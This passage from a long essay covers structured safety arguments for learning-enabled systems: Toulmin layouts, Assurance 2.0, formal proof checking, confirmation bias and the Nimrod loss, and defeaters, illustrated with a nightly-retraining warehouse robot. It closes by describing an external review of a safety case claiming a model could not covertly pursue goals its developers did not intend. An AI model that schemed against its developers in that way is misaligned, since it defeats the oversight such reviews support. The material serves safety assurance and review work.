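| Analysis | Modelling and simulation | Does it address the claim? Are there defeating conditions? | The robot runs in simulated aisles |
| Analysis | Inference | Is it cogent? Are there defeating facts? | Speed and braking force give the stopping distance |
| Construction | Procedure | Will following it make the claim true here? | Staff clear an aisle before the robot enters |
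| Construction | Organisational process | Will the process make the claim true? | A committee reviews every near miss |
| Construction | Delegation | Do the two parties want the same things? | The warehouse leaves retraining to the maker |

The types form a hierarchy, and each type inherits the questions of the types above it. Expert opinion and common knowledge both belong to a subtype called attestation, so anyone who relies on an expert must also ask whether the claim is knowable and whether it is a matter for agreement. For example, a team can decide by agreement which metal to use for a wheel, but not what the metal's tensile strength is.

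A single question in the table may also cover several others. For example, a lawyer assessing an expert would want to know who she is, what her field is, whether the conclusion falls within it, whether she is biased, and whether she could reasonably have inferred what she says.

The list was still changing as the project ended. In October 2021, Shapiro, Mesmer and colleagues presented only three families in *Towards a Tool for Managing Validation Arguments in Systems Engineering*. Construction was added some time in the next six months, and such a late addition is some reason to expect others. The authors acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the list covers engineering arguments in general, and they planned to check it against examples as different from each other as possible.

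Construction is nevertheless a valuable addition for systems that learn. Mesmer and colleagues count software among the things to which an engineer can delegate, as when a rover team hands path planning to software it has validated. Nightly retraining also looks like delegation, because the warehouse hands the choice of speed to a training procedure. The critical question is then whether the reward matches the warehouse's goals, and a reward that penalises only emergency stops does not.

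### How the rover argument grows

The main example is an argument that a rover will succeed on Mars. It begins with one premise, one warrant and one conclusion: the rover completes its tasks on Earth, so by analogy it will do so on Mars.

An engineer then asks what supports the premise. In the editing tool that the team imagines, she moves down the hierarchy from analysis to inference and picks a template that derives a conclusion from a list of conditions. When prompted, she enters three conditions: the rover's average speed meets its specification, wheel slippage meets its specification, and the wheels can withstand the expected loads. The report calls these "mutually exclusive conditions", although a good rover meets all three at once. The 2021 slides use "collective exhaustive cases", which fits better, but the list is not exhaustive, because a rover that met all three conditions could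 still run out of power. An engineer who asks whether there are defeating facts should find that omission.

Next, a second engineer doubts the inference from Earth to Mars. The tool collects every critical question attached to analogy, including the inherited ones. He answers yes to whether the claim is subject to analysis, but no to "Are the source and target environments, tasks, and systems sufficiently close?" The tool then offers two likely forms of counter-argument, expert opinion and statistical inference. He chooses expert opinion and fills in the blanks with Jay, a highly reliable expert in systems engineering.

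The diagram now has a red link from Jay's opinion to the analogy. Jay argues that success on Earth is a poor reason to expect success on Mars, not that the rover will fail there. If he is right, the conclusion loses its support and needs a better analogy or another argument. Jay's opinion is also a warrant, so it has its own critical questions. Mesmer and colleagues note that his expertise does not perfectly match the topic, and a project that took his objection seriously would probably look for someone who knows Martian soil.

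Elsewhere in the diagram, a physical test of fracture strength supports the claim that the wheels can withstand the loads, and a simulation counts against it. A second expert, Joe, objects that the simulation is inappropriate. In the 2021 slides, Shapiro and colleagues had the results the other way round, with the wheel too weak in the test but strong enough in the simulation. The difference doesn't matter because the wheel is imaginary, but it does show that the example illustrates a notation and isn't a record of anyone validating a rover.

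Engineers can also respond to an objection by changing what the rover does. If the objection is that the rover may slip, they can write a procedure that steers it around loose soil. The claim about slippage then rests on a construction warrant, and the critical question is whether the procedure will work in this context. This is an advantage of starting the argument at the first concept, because an objection raised before engineers build the rover can still change the design.

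### What the project left untried

Mesmer and colleagues make a modest claim for Toulmin's method in the Huntsville report, their framework for "adaptive and learning-enabled systems". They write that it "could augment" the widely used methods that confirm static behaviour, by adding a structured argument that an evolving capability will succeed in the field. They don't propose to replace those methods, and their table shows why they couldn't, because a warrant that relies on a test has no support until somebody runs the test. Toulmin's method adds a place to write down why a result from January should still count in March, and a list of ways to challenge that reason.

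The project never tested whether engineers could fill in that place for a learning system. The rover in its main example does not learn. Neither does the vacuum-cleaning robot's wheel in the report's worked calculation, where a firm must choose between a cheap three-spoke design and an expensive six-spoke one and wants to know what a fracture test would be worth. The nearest thing to a learning system in the findings is Shapiro's watering controller, and its warrant is the pumpkin. The report's list of next steps does not include a trial on a system that changes in use.

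The method still hasn't been demonstrated on the kind of system that motivated it. This gap in the evidence doesn't refute the method, and a rover was a sensible place to start because engineers have argued about rovers for decades and can tell whether a diagram captures the argument. But the step from rovers to learning systems is itself an argument by analogy, so Jay's question applies to it.

The team had also not yet built a prototype of its software. It planned an editor in which developers would define templates and engineers would fill them in, with an audit trail and checks on which parts of a validation were complete. It borrowed ideas from existing programs for writing assurance cases in other notations. The report lists two presentations as its output and proposes titles for three papers. In a summary that SERC published that June, Mesmer and colleagues still call the work "initial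 research" and describe the prototype as a future step.

No released tool or trial appears to have followed. SERC's outlook article in INCOSE's *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering* (2026), a special issue of the magazine that carried the 2020 paper, does not mention Toulmin, although Sitterle co-wrote both pieces. She and her two co-authors suggest that purpose-built systems with frozen parameters might pass through acceptance testing much as traditional systems do. For other systems, they call for new test strategies that can deal with the complex ways in which AI-enabled systems change once people use them. A short survey may leave out a good idea, so the omission proves little, but the need they describe is the same one described in the 2020 paper.

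In *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues tested whether Toulmin's layout helps people evaluate and communicate arguments. They gave participants two articles of about 2,000 words each, and the layout helped with one but not the other. Participants found the structures hard to produce, and different people drew very different structures from the same text.

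They were interested in software for information analysts, and analyzing someone else's article is different from building an argument about one's own machine. The variation is still worrying. If two assessors can read the same test records and write down different warrants, approval may depend on who assesses the system, as Holloway and Graydon suspected in aviation. Templates and critical questions might reduce the variation, since they prompt every user for the same things. An experiment could test this cheaply without a rover.

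### Is last month's robot close enough?

Suppose the warehouse uses last month's delivery logs to support a claim about the robot tonight. The warrant is an analogy, so the critical question is whether the task, the environment and the system are similar enough in both cases.

The task is the same, since the robot still carries pallets. The environment has changed a little, partly because people have adapted to the robot, and an inspector can judge that change by walking round the building. It is harder to judge how much the system has changed after thirty nights of retraining.

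A small difference in parameters between the two versions is weak evidence that the two robots act alike. A tiny change to a learned model's parameters may change its behaviour a lot, while a large change may have no effect.

It seems better to compare behaviour. An engineer replays last month's 6,000 deliveries and records the speed that each version chooses at every moment. Say that the versions agree almost everywhere. Now imagine a situation that arises about once in 73,000 deliveries, or once a year, in which last month's robot would have stopped and today's would hit someone. The chance that 6,000 logged deliveries include even one instance of it is

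1 − (1 − 1/73,000)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 8%.

So the comparison would have about an eleven in twelve chance of missing the one difference that matters. The engineer could improve her chances by deliberately looking for such situations, but she would need some idea of where to look.

Comparing each version only with its predecessor doesn't help, because small changes add up to large ones. Suppose the robot takes a certain corner 1% faster each night. Any reasonable person would call two successive versions "sufficiently close", so every nightly comparison would pass. But after thirty nights the robot takes the corner 35% faster (1.01³⁰ ≈ 1.35) and, since braking distance grows with the square of speed, needs 82% more distance to brake.

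Jay had an easier job because people can list the differences between Earth and Mars, large as they are, and measure many of them. Engineers can also compensate for some, for instance by building a test vehicle that weighs on Earth what the rover will weigh on Mars. Nobody has a similar list of how a robot changes over thirty nights of retraining. An expert's opinion doesn't solve the problem either, because it applies to the version she examined, and the robot retrains again that night.

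Toulmin's method locates the problem precisely. The logs are accurate and the claim may well be true, but one hexagon between them in the diagram is in doubt, and the critical question identifies what would remove that doubt. However, Mesmer and colleagues give no measure of closeness and no threshold for "sufficiently". It is hard to see how a general method could, since the answer depends on the claim. For example, thirty nights of drift may not matter for a claim about battery life.

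The reasoning is also circular. To answer yes with confidence, the engineer has to know how today's robot behaves in the situations where it could hurt someone, and if she knew that, she would hardly need last month's logs. She can avoid this problem if something other than observation guarantees that the two versions are alike in the relevant respect. For example, a separate controller that retraining cannot alter could hold the robot below a fixed speed at every corner. Drift in the learned component could not then push the robot past that speed, and the argument about corner speed would rest on a construction warrant instead of the analogy. The engineer would still have to show that the controller works and that its speed limit is low enough to protect someone who steps out from behind the shelving.

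## What formal logic can check in an argument

Mesmer and colleagues call Toulmin's method formal and describe its results as "soft" proofs, but they also write that argumentation, rather than proof, is the right model for judging whether a system is valid. These statements are compatible because "formal" has several meanings. For each meaning, a computer can catch a different kind of mistake in an argument.

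### Layout, types and deduction

An argument is formal in its *layout* when rules fix which kinds of box its diagram may contain and which boxes may connect, while the text inside the boxes stays ordinary English. Toulmin's six parts are a layout. A program can easily check a layout, for example by finding every claim that has no grounds, but it cannot check whether the grounds are any good.

An argument can also have a *typed vocabulary*, in which each term belongs to a category and a program rejects terms of the wrong category. If a reusable argument has a blank for a system's name, type checking stops an engineer from filling it with "railway hazards". The critical questions from Huntsville could work similarly. Mesmer and colleagues suggest that an editor could warn the user when an expert's conclusion lies outside her field, though someone would first have to label both the field and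 the conclusion.

In the strictest sense, a formal argument is *deductive*, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. In an *inductive* argument, true premises only make the conclusion likely, and later evidence may overturn it. A deductive argument can be written in plain English, as in "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal." If someone translates the argument into symbols, a program called a *proof checker* can confirm that each step follows.

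Toulmin argued against using deduction as the standard for practical argument, so his method is formal only in its layout. The Huntsville team adds types to the method, but the team's "soft" proofs remain inductive because even a relevant, unbiased expert can be wrong.

### One fragment in two notations

Most engineers who draw assurance cases use one of two notations that emerged in the 1990s. In *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), a claim is a *goal*, the way of arguing for it is a *strategy*, and the evidence is a *solution*. *Context* boxes record the setting in which a goal applies. *Claims-Arguments-Evidence* (CAE) uses fewer kinds of box, one each for claims, arguments and evidence. In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (2019), Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues trace CAE back to Toulmin, among others, and use it to look for gaps in the case for an experimental driverless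 vehicle.

The table shows the same piece of the frozen robot's argument in both.

| Content | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The robot strikes someone on fewer than 1 in 1,000 deliveries | Goal | Claim |
| It carries pallets in this warehouse, on the present shifts | Context | Part of the claim's wording |
| Argue from a long run of clean deliveries | Strategy | Argument |
| A more dangerous robot would rarely manage such a run | Justification | Side-claim |
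| The robot has made 3,000 deliveries and struck no one | Goal | Subclaim |
| Fifteen days of delivery logs | Solution | Evidence |

Neither notation requires the step from the clean run to the claim to be deductive. Ordinary GSN even lets an engineer leave out the justification. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) adjusts the notation to prevent this omission, and treats a conclusion's validity as undefined until someone states the justification. This in effect makes Toulmin's warrant compulsory, but the warrant may still be weak.

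### Rushby's two kinds of doubt

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, wants to make the reasoning in safety cases deductive. *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (Rushby, 2013) divides doubts about a safety case into two kinds. *Epistemic doubt* is about what engineers know of the system and its surroundings, and *logic doubt* is about whether their conclusions follow from what they know. Rushby proposes using proof checkers to deal with logic doubt so that human reviewers can spend their time on epistemic doubt, where they are needed.

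He thinks Toulmin's layout reflects the technology of the 1950s. A writer has to anticipate objections in a printed argument because the reader cannot ask questions. With automated deduction, a reader can remove an assumption and see at once where the proof fails.

Rushby does not expect to reduce everything to symbols, so where a premise depends on judgement, he would let the proof use a rule equivalent to "because an expert says so", with the expert's reasons attached as a comment. He would then have engineers break long comments into smaller claims joined by explicit reasoning. He also prefers simple limits to detailed simulations. For instance, the warehouse robot's safety argument needs the robot's maximum stopping distance, and doubts about that one number should be easier to settle than doubts about all the equations in a model of its brakes.

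Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, turns this into a rule for reading a whole case, which he pictures as a tree with its main claim at the top and its evidence at the leaves. At a leaf, people weigh the evidence by asking how likely it would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. If the evidence is strong enough, they accept the claim as a premise. Above the leaves, he allows only deduction, so a higher claim counts as established when all the claims beneath it are true and together imply it.

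Rushby gives two reasons for excluding inductive steps. First, an assurance case is usually too large for anyone to hold in mind, so reviewers need to check it one step at a time, which they can do when a step is deductive. Second, an inductive step has a gap, and he argues that the engineer must believe either that the gap is insignificant or that something elsewhere in the case takes care of it. If the gap is insignificant, she could have called the step deductive. If the step depends on something elsewhere, nobody can check it by itself.

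This reasoning is slightly incomplete, because an engineer may think that a gap is real but small and that nothing else in the case covers it. Rushby's other reason applies here. Some unstated assumption would close the gap, and until the engineer states it, she cannot judge how doubtful it is, so she is only guessing that the gap is small.

### Assurance 2.0

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield, of the safety consultancy Adelard and City, University of London, built these ideas into a method for writing cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, ask that steps be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They restrict engineers to five kinds of step, called blocks, which came from a study of actual safety cases:

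- *Concretion* makes a vague claim precise, as when "safe" becomes a maximum collision rate.
- *Substitution* replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing, such as a simulated robot.
- *Decomposition* splits a claim into parts, such as one for each aisle.
- *Calculation* works out one value from others.
- *Evidence incorporation* connects a claim to the evidence for it.

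Most steps need a *side-claim*, which states the condition that makes the step deductive. Suppose the warehouse splits the claim "the robot strikes no one in the building" into one claim per aisle. The side-claim is that the listed aisles make up the whole building. An engineer who tries to support it will notice that the list leaves out the loading bay and the crossings between aisles.

Early in a project, engineers may not know what would make a step deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a placeholder side-claim, "something missing here", with no evidence beneath it. Work can then continue while the diagram still shows that the step is incomplete.

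The finished case must be *indefeasible*, a standard that Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes from epistemology, the study of knowledge. Engineers must have searched thoroughly for doubts, called defeaters, and no credible doubt that would change the conclusion may remain. They may accept small doubts that they have examined. The premises still need only be plausible, so the conclusion is plausible rather than certain.

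This standard is harder to meet for a robot that retrains every night. A search for doubts made in June covers only the software that existed then. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a case is no longer indefeasible when there may be doubts nobody knows about.

### Closing a gap in the robot's argument

Here is a step that many people would accept at first sight:

*The robot has been tested on 3,000 deliveries. Therefore it is safe.*

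To make the argument deductive, an engineer first has to define "safe". She can use the lenient target of fewer than 1 strike in 1,000 deliveries.

The claim "tested on 3,000 deliveries" also needs to be more precise. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar case from the nuclear industry, in which an analyst starts from the statement that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures, so they change the statement to N successive successes and no other failures.

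The engineer can now write out her premises:

1. The robot has made exactly 3,000 deliveries and struck no one on any of them.
2. Each delivery carried the same chance of a strike, whatever happened on the others.
3. The people, loads and shelving will stay the same in every way that affects this chance.
4. So will the brakes, motors and sensors.
5. The software that will drive the robot is the software that drove it on those deliveries.
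6. Nothing else affects the chance of a strike.

By the 3/*p* rule, a robot whose chance of a strike was 1 in 1,000 or more would complete 3,000 clean deliveries less than 5% of the time. So the following conclusion is certain, given the premises: *either the robot's chance of striking someone on a future delivery is below 1 in 1,000, or the test was a run of luck that happens less than 5% of the time.*

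This is longer than "therefore it is safe" and establishes less, but some of the extra length is useful. Premise 4 is there because an engineer who tries to support premise 6 soon thinks of the brakes. "Unless the brakes wear", which was a rebuttal in Toulmin's layout, becomes a premise in a deductive argument, and somebody has to support it, for instance with maintenance records.

When the robot's software is frozen, premise 5 is the easiest of the six to establish, because a technician only has to check that the installed software matches the archived copy. Bloomfield and Rushby include the same premise as one of three subclaims in their example of a sound test procedure. The other two are that the tests are run soundly and that their results are judged soundly. Sound judgment of results matters in the warehouse too, because the log may show a clean delivery even if the robot brushed someone's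 sleeve.

When the robot retrains nightly, premise 5 is false by the next morning. In addition, fifteen different versions made the 3,000 deliveries. The engineer can repair the argument by applying premise 2 to each version separately and replacing premise 5 with this:

*No future version will be more likely to strike someone than those fifteen versions were on average.*

To see that the repair works, let the fifteen versions have chances *p*₁ to *p*₁₅ of striking someone on a delivery, with average *p̄*. Each made 200 deliveries, so the chance that they all stayed clean is

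(1 − *p*₁)²⁰⁰ × … × (1 − *p*₁₅)²⁰⁰ ≤ (1 − *p̄*)³⁰⁰⁰,

because factors with a fixed average have their largest product when they are equal. The clean run therefore counts against a high average at least as strongly as it counted against a high rate for one version. With the new premise, the limit also covers future versions, and the argument is valid again.

However, the new premise is much harder to support than the old one because it is about software that does not exist yet, which no technician can compare with an archived copy. The fifteen days of logs provide little evidence of what the training procedure will do next.

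Making the step deductive has replaced an unstated gap in the argument with an explicit premise that people can dispute and look for evidence about, but it has not made the robot safer, or even the conclusion more probable.

### What Graydon could not find

Patrick Graydon, who co-wrote the NASA study of DO-178C, asked in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) whether formalizing assurance arguments is worth the trouble. He observed that replacing "we looked for hazards properly" with "we have identified all hazards" makes a safety argument deductive but only moves the inductive part elsewhere. Someone still has to judge whether the list is complete.

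He searched four digital libraries for proposals to formalise safety and security arguments. After reading titles and abstracts he had 72 papers, of which 20 met his criteria. Some defined the layout of GSN mathematically, while others translated claims into logic or generated diagrams from finished proofs. Six of the twenty claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in an argument's conclusion. None gave substantial evidence of a benefit, and only Rushby acknowledged that the benefit was a hypothesis that needed testing.

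Haley and colleagues, one of the groups in the survey, write an outer argument in symbolic logic to prove that a system meets a security requirement, then support its assumptions with inner arguments in an extended version of Toulmin's layout. In their example, the proof assumes that anyone with the personnel department's credentials works there. They support this in the inner argument by describing how staff hand out credentials, and add the rebuttal that a member of the department may be dishonest. This arrangement suits Rushby's division well because it applies Toulmin's method at the leaves. But some of the group's industrial partners saw no use for the outer proof and wanted to go straight to the inner arguments.

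Graydon also looked for evidence that real arguments contain the kind of error a proof checker would catch. A checker can find a *formal fallacy*, which is a flaw in an argument's form, such as assuming the conclusion, but not an *informal fallacy*, which depends on what the words mean. Only one of the papers tried to provide such evidence. It cited a review of three safety arguments by Greenwell and colleagues, who had found 45 fallacies of seven kinds, none of them strictly formal. Sixteen of the fallacies were reasons that did not suit the claim, and ten were misleading uses of language.

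Three arguments are a small sample, and the reviewers may have missed some errors. Each of two reviewers overlooked fallacies that the other had flagged. Graydon points out that nobody knew how well people spot formal fallacies, so the review does not prove that such fallacies are rare, though it does remove the main evidence that they are common.

He uses a fictional company, the Desert Bank, to illustrate an error that no checker can catch. Banks are next to rivers, and the Desert Bank is a bank, so a logic program concludes that the Desert Bank is next to a river. A person sees immediately that "bank" has two meanings, but the program treats both uses as the same symbol.

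The warehouse engineers could easily make the same mistake with the word "robot". In "the robot made 3,000 clean deliveries in January", it means a machine with January's software, but in "the robot will work here in March", it means a machine with different software. If the engineers use a single symbol for both, a proof checker will accept an argument that applies January's results to March. This error is harder to notice than the one about the bank because the machine looks the same in both months.

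Formalisation may also do harm. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors need to read a safety case, and many have never learned symbolic logic. If they misunderstand a formal argument and make more safety mistakes than the checker prevents, the system becomes more dangerous. Graydon proposed experiments to test this, such as comparing how long readers from these professions take to read formal and informal versions of the same argument, and how well they understand each.

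### Tools since 2015

Assurance 2.0 avoids part of this objection because its deductive steps can stay in ordinary language, which a manager can read. It may also help with some informal fallacies. An engineer who has to write "these are all the aisles" is more likely to notice if she has missed one, although no program can tell her so. These benefits are plausible, but Bloomfield and Rushby offered little evidence for them in 2020. They reported "some success" in training engineers and managers, and planned to evaluate the method in industry along lines Graydon had suggested.

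Cheikes and colleagues found that Toulmin's layout helped readers with one of two articles, but their experiment doesn't settle the question because it tested a layout, not deduction. For a simple, direct test, researchers could give two groups of engineers the same case for a learning robot, one as loose prose and the other with every side-claim written out, and count how many in each group notice that the test results belong to an earlier version of the robot.

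The tools have improved. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) applies logic programming to Assurance 2.0 cases. In logic programming, a program works out what follows from stated facts and rules. The method is meant to analyse what a case means as well as how its parts connect.

In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) connect the argument to the verification results that support it. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. They describe its behaviour in mathematical models, and programs called model checkers examine every course of events that the models allow. When the required properties or the results from one of the two checkers change, their tool rewrites the corresponding GSN diagram. Engineers must still link the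 other checker's results by hand. The tool covers the design phase, and the parts of the framework that would cover the robot in use and after updates are still proposals.

This would save clerical work and keep some diagrams from going out of date. But the tool would update the argument only when the specification or the checker's results changed. If the warehouse robot retrained overnight and nobody updated the checker's model of it, the checker would have no new results, and the tool would leave yesterday's argument in place.

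Engineers also often use premises they know to be false. *Understanding* (2026) compares Assurance 2.0 with the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls such a useful idealisation a "felicitous falsehood". Premise 2 of the robot's argument is an example, since real deliveries are not truly independent. *Understanding* suggests that side-claims can justify such idealisations, and that Assurance 2.0 should represent them more explicitly. A proof checker treats premise 2 like one that is exactly true, so the engineer has to work out separately how much the falsehood matters.

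### A valid argument about the wrong software

Rushby has used a verification system to check a version of the ontological argument, which aims to prove that God exists. The proof is formally correct, but he expects most readers to closely examine its premises and exactly what it has proved. A safety case deserves the same scrutiny.

For the frozen robot, a checker's approval would still be useful because it would show that the conclusion follows from the six premises. Anyone who rejected the conclusion would then have to say which premise is false. A reviewer could spend her time in the warehouse inspecting shelving and brakes instead of checking the reasoning for gaps.

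The checker can test whether an argument is valid, but it cannot show that any premise is true. Validity depends only on how the statements relate to each other. Retraining the robot does not change those statements, so an argument that passed before retraining will still pass afterwards, whatever the robot has learned.

A typed vocabulary offers a partial remedy. The engineers could put a version number on every test result and every claim, and have a program reject any step that combines different numbers without a stated reason. The program would then reject any use of the logs from versions 1 to 15 as evidence about version 16 until somebody asserted that version 16 is no more dangerous than the earlier versions were on average. But it would accept that assertion whether or not anyone had tested version 16.

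## Counter-arguments and the danger of arguing one side

Someone has to claim that version 16 is no more dangerous than earlier versions, and it will usually be an engineer at the robot's maker, who believes in the robot and wants the warehouse to approve it.

She can mislead the warehouse without lying. Suppose she has 18,000 clean deliveries, a good simulator result, and eleven complaints from staff that the robot passed too close. She includes the deliveries and the simulator result because they plainly support her claim, and leaves out the complaints because they are vague and none mentions an injury. Every statement in her argument is true and every claim is supported by evidence, but she looked only for evidence that the robot is safe.

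Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and believe whatever fits a conclusion one already holds. A structured argument can make it worse. An engineer who sees an empty box under a claim looks for support to put there, and once the boxes are full, the work looks finished. The reviewer then sees only the evidence she chose. To find what she left out, he would have to notice that complaints he has never heard about are missing.

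### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why the system is safe. An engineer can write such an argument without asking why the system might be unsafe. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias first among the problems Leveson identifies.

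The bias may also spread to the regulator, who is supposed to catch it. In *NYTimes* (2014), an email discussion among safety engineers on the System Safety Mailing List, Andrew Rae reports Leveson's suggestion that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of its presenters, when the regulator should be their adversary.

Some people who work on safety cases accept much of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject several common criticisms because these rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they call the risk of confirmation bias credible. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reporting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias.

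Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, replied to Rae by asking why, if the bias is such a big problem, it doesn't affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the regulator's behalf. Many of them work for the manufacturer, so they ought to be at least as biased. Possibly they are protected because they mostly check designs against requirements that somebody else wrote, so they have less freedom to choose which evidence counts. If that is right, a fixed standard like DO-178C gives some protection against bias that a free-form argument lacks, even though Holloway and Graydon found few reasons written down in it.

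### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The people responsible for the aircraft's safety case had concluded that it was safe.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009) is the report of the official inquiry, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, into the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230. Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, identifies the most likely cause as fuel that overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air duct. The danger came from three design decisions over about twenty years. The manufacturer's predecessors fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

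The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, a Ministry of Defence team carried out the third, and the company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Their list of hazards included the fire risk, as Hazard H73. But BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The Ministry's team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

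Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Stevens criticised the same reasoning in NASA's decisions about the Space Shuttle, and it could easily recur at the warehouse after 90 days without a collision.

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, adds that nobody at the aircraft's home base had any part in the safety case and very few people there knew it existed. He calls many military safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers argued that the equipment was safe instead of examining what could make it unsafe. He has the same worry about GSN diagrams, which start from the goal the engineer wants to reach. He has seen some that were yards long and warns that readers find false comfort in complexity.

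Nimrod supports Leveson's objection only in part. Confirmation bias fits the "safe anyway" assumption well, but it does not explain why a company concealed open hazards or why an adviser signed reports he hadn't read. People who behave like that would defeat a checklist too. Haddon-Cave himself calls safety cases invaluable when used properly. He recommended that the Ministry keep them but make them shorter, write them in-house with the help of crews and maintainers, and rename them "Risk Cases". The British military did keep them, and the MAA's safety case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, has a chapter on pitfalls that draws on Nimrod.

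H73 is a discouraging example for anyone who hopes to fix the problem by writing doubts down. It had been written down, but the others signed without anyone having to resolve it first.

Nimrod is also a case that people studied because it ended in disaster. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined how often the reasoning in industrial safety cases is fallacious. Graydon cites 45 fallacies from their three cases, an average of 15 each. The most common kind was giving the wrong sort of reason for a claim. An engineer would make this error by offering the maker's quality certificate as proof that the robot stops for people. The study doesn't show that confirmation bias caused these errors, or that other kinds of approval document contain fewer. But an engineer could catch many of them by trying to attack her own argument.

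### Three kinds of defeater

The main reply to Leveson is to require that attack as part of the method. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step between them, and each of these has its own kind of defeater.

| Kind | What it attacks | Example for the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Video shows the robot clipping a worker's heel |
| Undermining | The evidence | The log records only impacts hard enough to trip a bumper switch, so "clean" deliveries may include light contact |
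| Undercutting | The inference | The log is accurate, but it describes versions that retraining has since replaced |

If the video is genuine, the claim that the robot strikes no one is false. The claim could still be true despite the faulty log and the replaced versions, but they remove a reason to believe it. Jay's objection to the Mars rover was also undercutting.

Learning in the field routinely produces undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If a system retrains every night, each update casts doubt on every inference from its earlier behaviour, even though nothing bad has happened and no new evidence has come in. A reviewer who looks only for accidents and complaints will miss this problem.

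### Confidence from removing doubts

John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, developed *eliminative argumentation*, a method built around defeaters. Suppose someone wants to know whether a lamp will light when she presses the switch. She could count how often it has lit before, or she could list the ways it might fail, such as a dead bulb, a power cut or a loose wire, and rule each one out. In eliminative argumentation, her confidence grows with each defeater she rules out, and after eliminating two of these three she can record her progress as "two out of three".

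The engineer at the robot's maker now has to examine the bumper switch or compare the log with video, because more clean deliveries do not help resolve the doubt about the switch. She must also answer the eleven complaints, which the argument now includes as doubts.

The count is a poor measure because it gives a fatal hazard the same weight as a trivial one. The Nimrod case would still have looked more than half finished with 40% of its hazards open. The engineer also controls the length of the list. If she lists three easy doubts and removes them, she scores three out of three, and a colleague who thinks of a fourth lowers the score. An organisation that rewards a high score therefore discourages people from looking for more doubts.

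A manager can get a rough idea of how many doubts are missing by having two people search separately. Say that one reviewer finds 12 doubts, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's doubts. If he is equally good at finding the others, his 10 are about half of all the doubts there are, which gives a total of

12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the reviewers found 16 doubts, so about four are missing. Biologists use the same formula to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate of four is probably too low, because both reviewers tend to notice the obvious doubts and overlook the subtle ones, so their lists overlap more than those from independent searches would.

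In Assurance 2.0, engineers attach a defeater to the part of the argument it attacks, then argue for or against the defeater. If they refute it, they leave it in the record with the reason, so that later reviewers can check the answer. If it is right, they have to change the system or the argument, or assess the remaining risk and get someone to accept it. Applying this rule honestly to H73 would have made the open hazard visible at handover.

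### Conflicting evidence in GSN

The Huntsville team's complaint that GSN could not show conflicting evidence was true of the core notation but out of date when the team delivered its report in April 2022. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) had added a way to show such evidence eleven months earlier, in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021).

An engineer can now draw a dashed "Challenges" arrow from a claim or a piece of evidence to any box or link in the diagram, and put a cross through whatever the challenge defeats. This lets her show all three kinds of defeater. She can also challenge a challenge, so the maker can answer a critic in the same diagram.

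The standard warns that it is easy to attack sound evidence when the fault lies in how the evidence is used, and this warning applies to learning systems. The robot's delivery log for January is accurate, so the cross should go not through the log but on the link between the log and a claim about March.

A cross can't show degrees, though, so if a physical test and a simulation disagree about a wheel, the diagram can show the conflict but not how much weight to give each result. The extension is also optional, so an engineer can still draw a valid GSN diagram with no challenges.

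### An outside review

The same engineer will not argue both sides equally well, which is a reason to bring in somebody else. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes an external review of an argument published by Google DeepMind. The company had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used internally, could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

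Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They tried to show that the system was not safe, as Leveson advises. Each read the case alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed it, so that they would not all follow the first person to speak.

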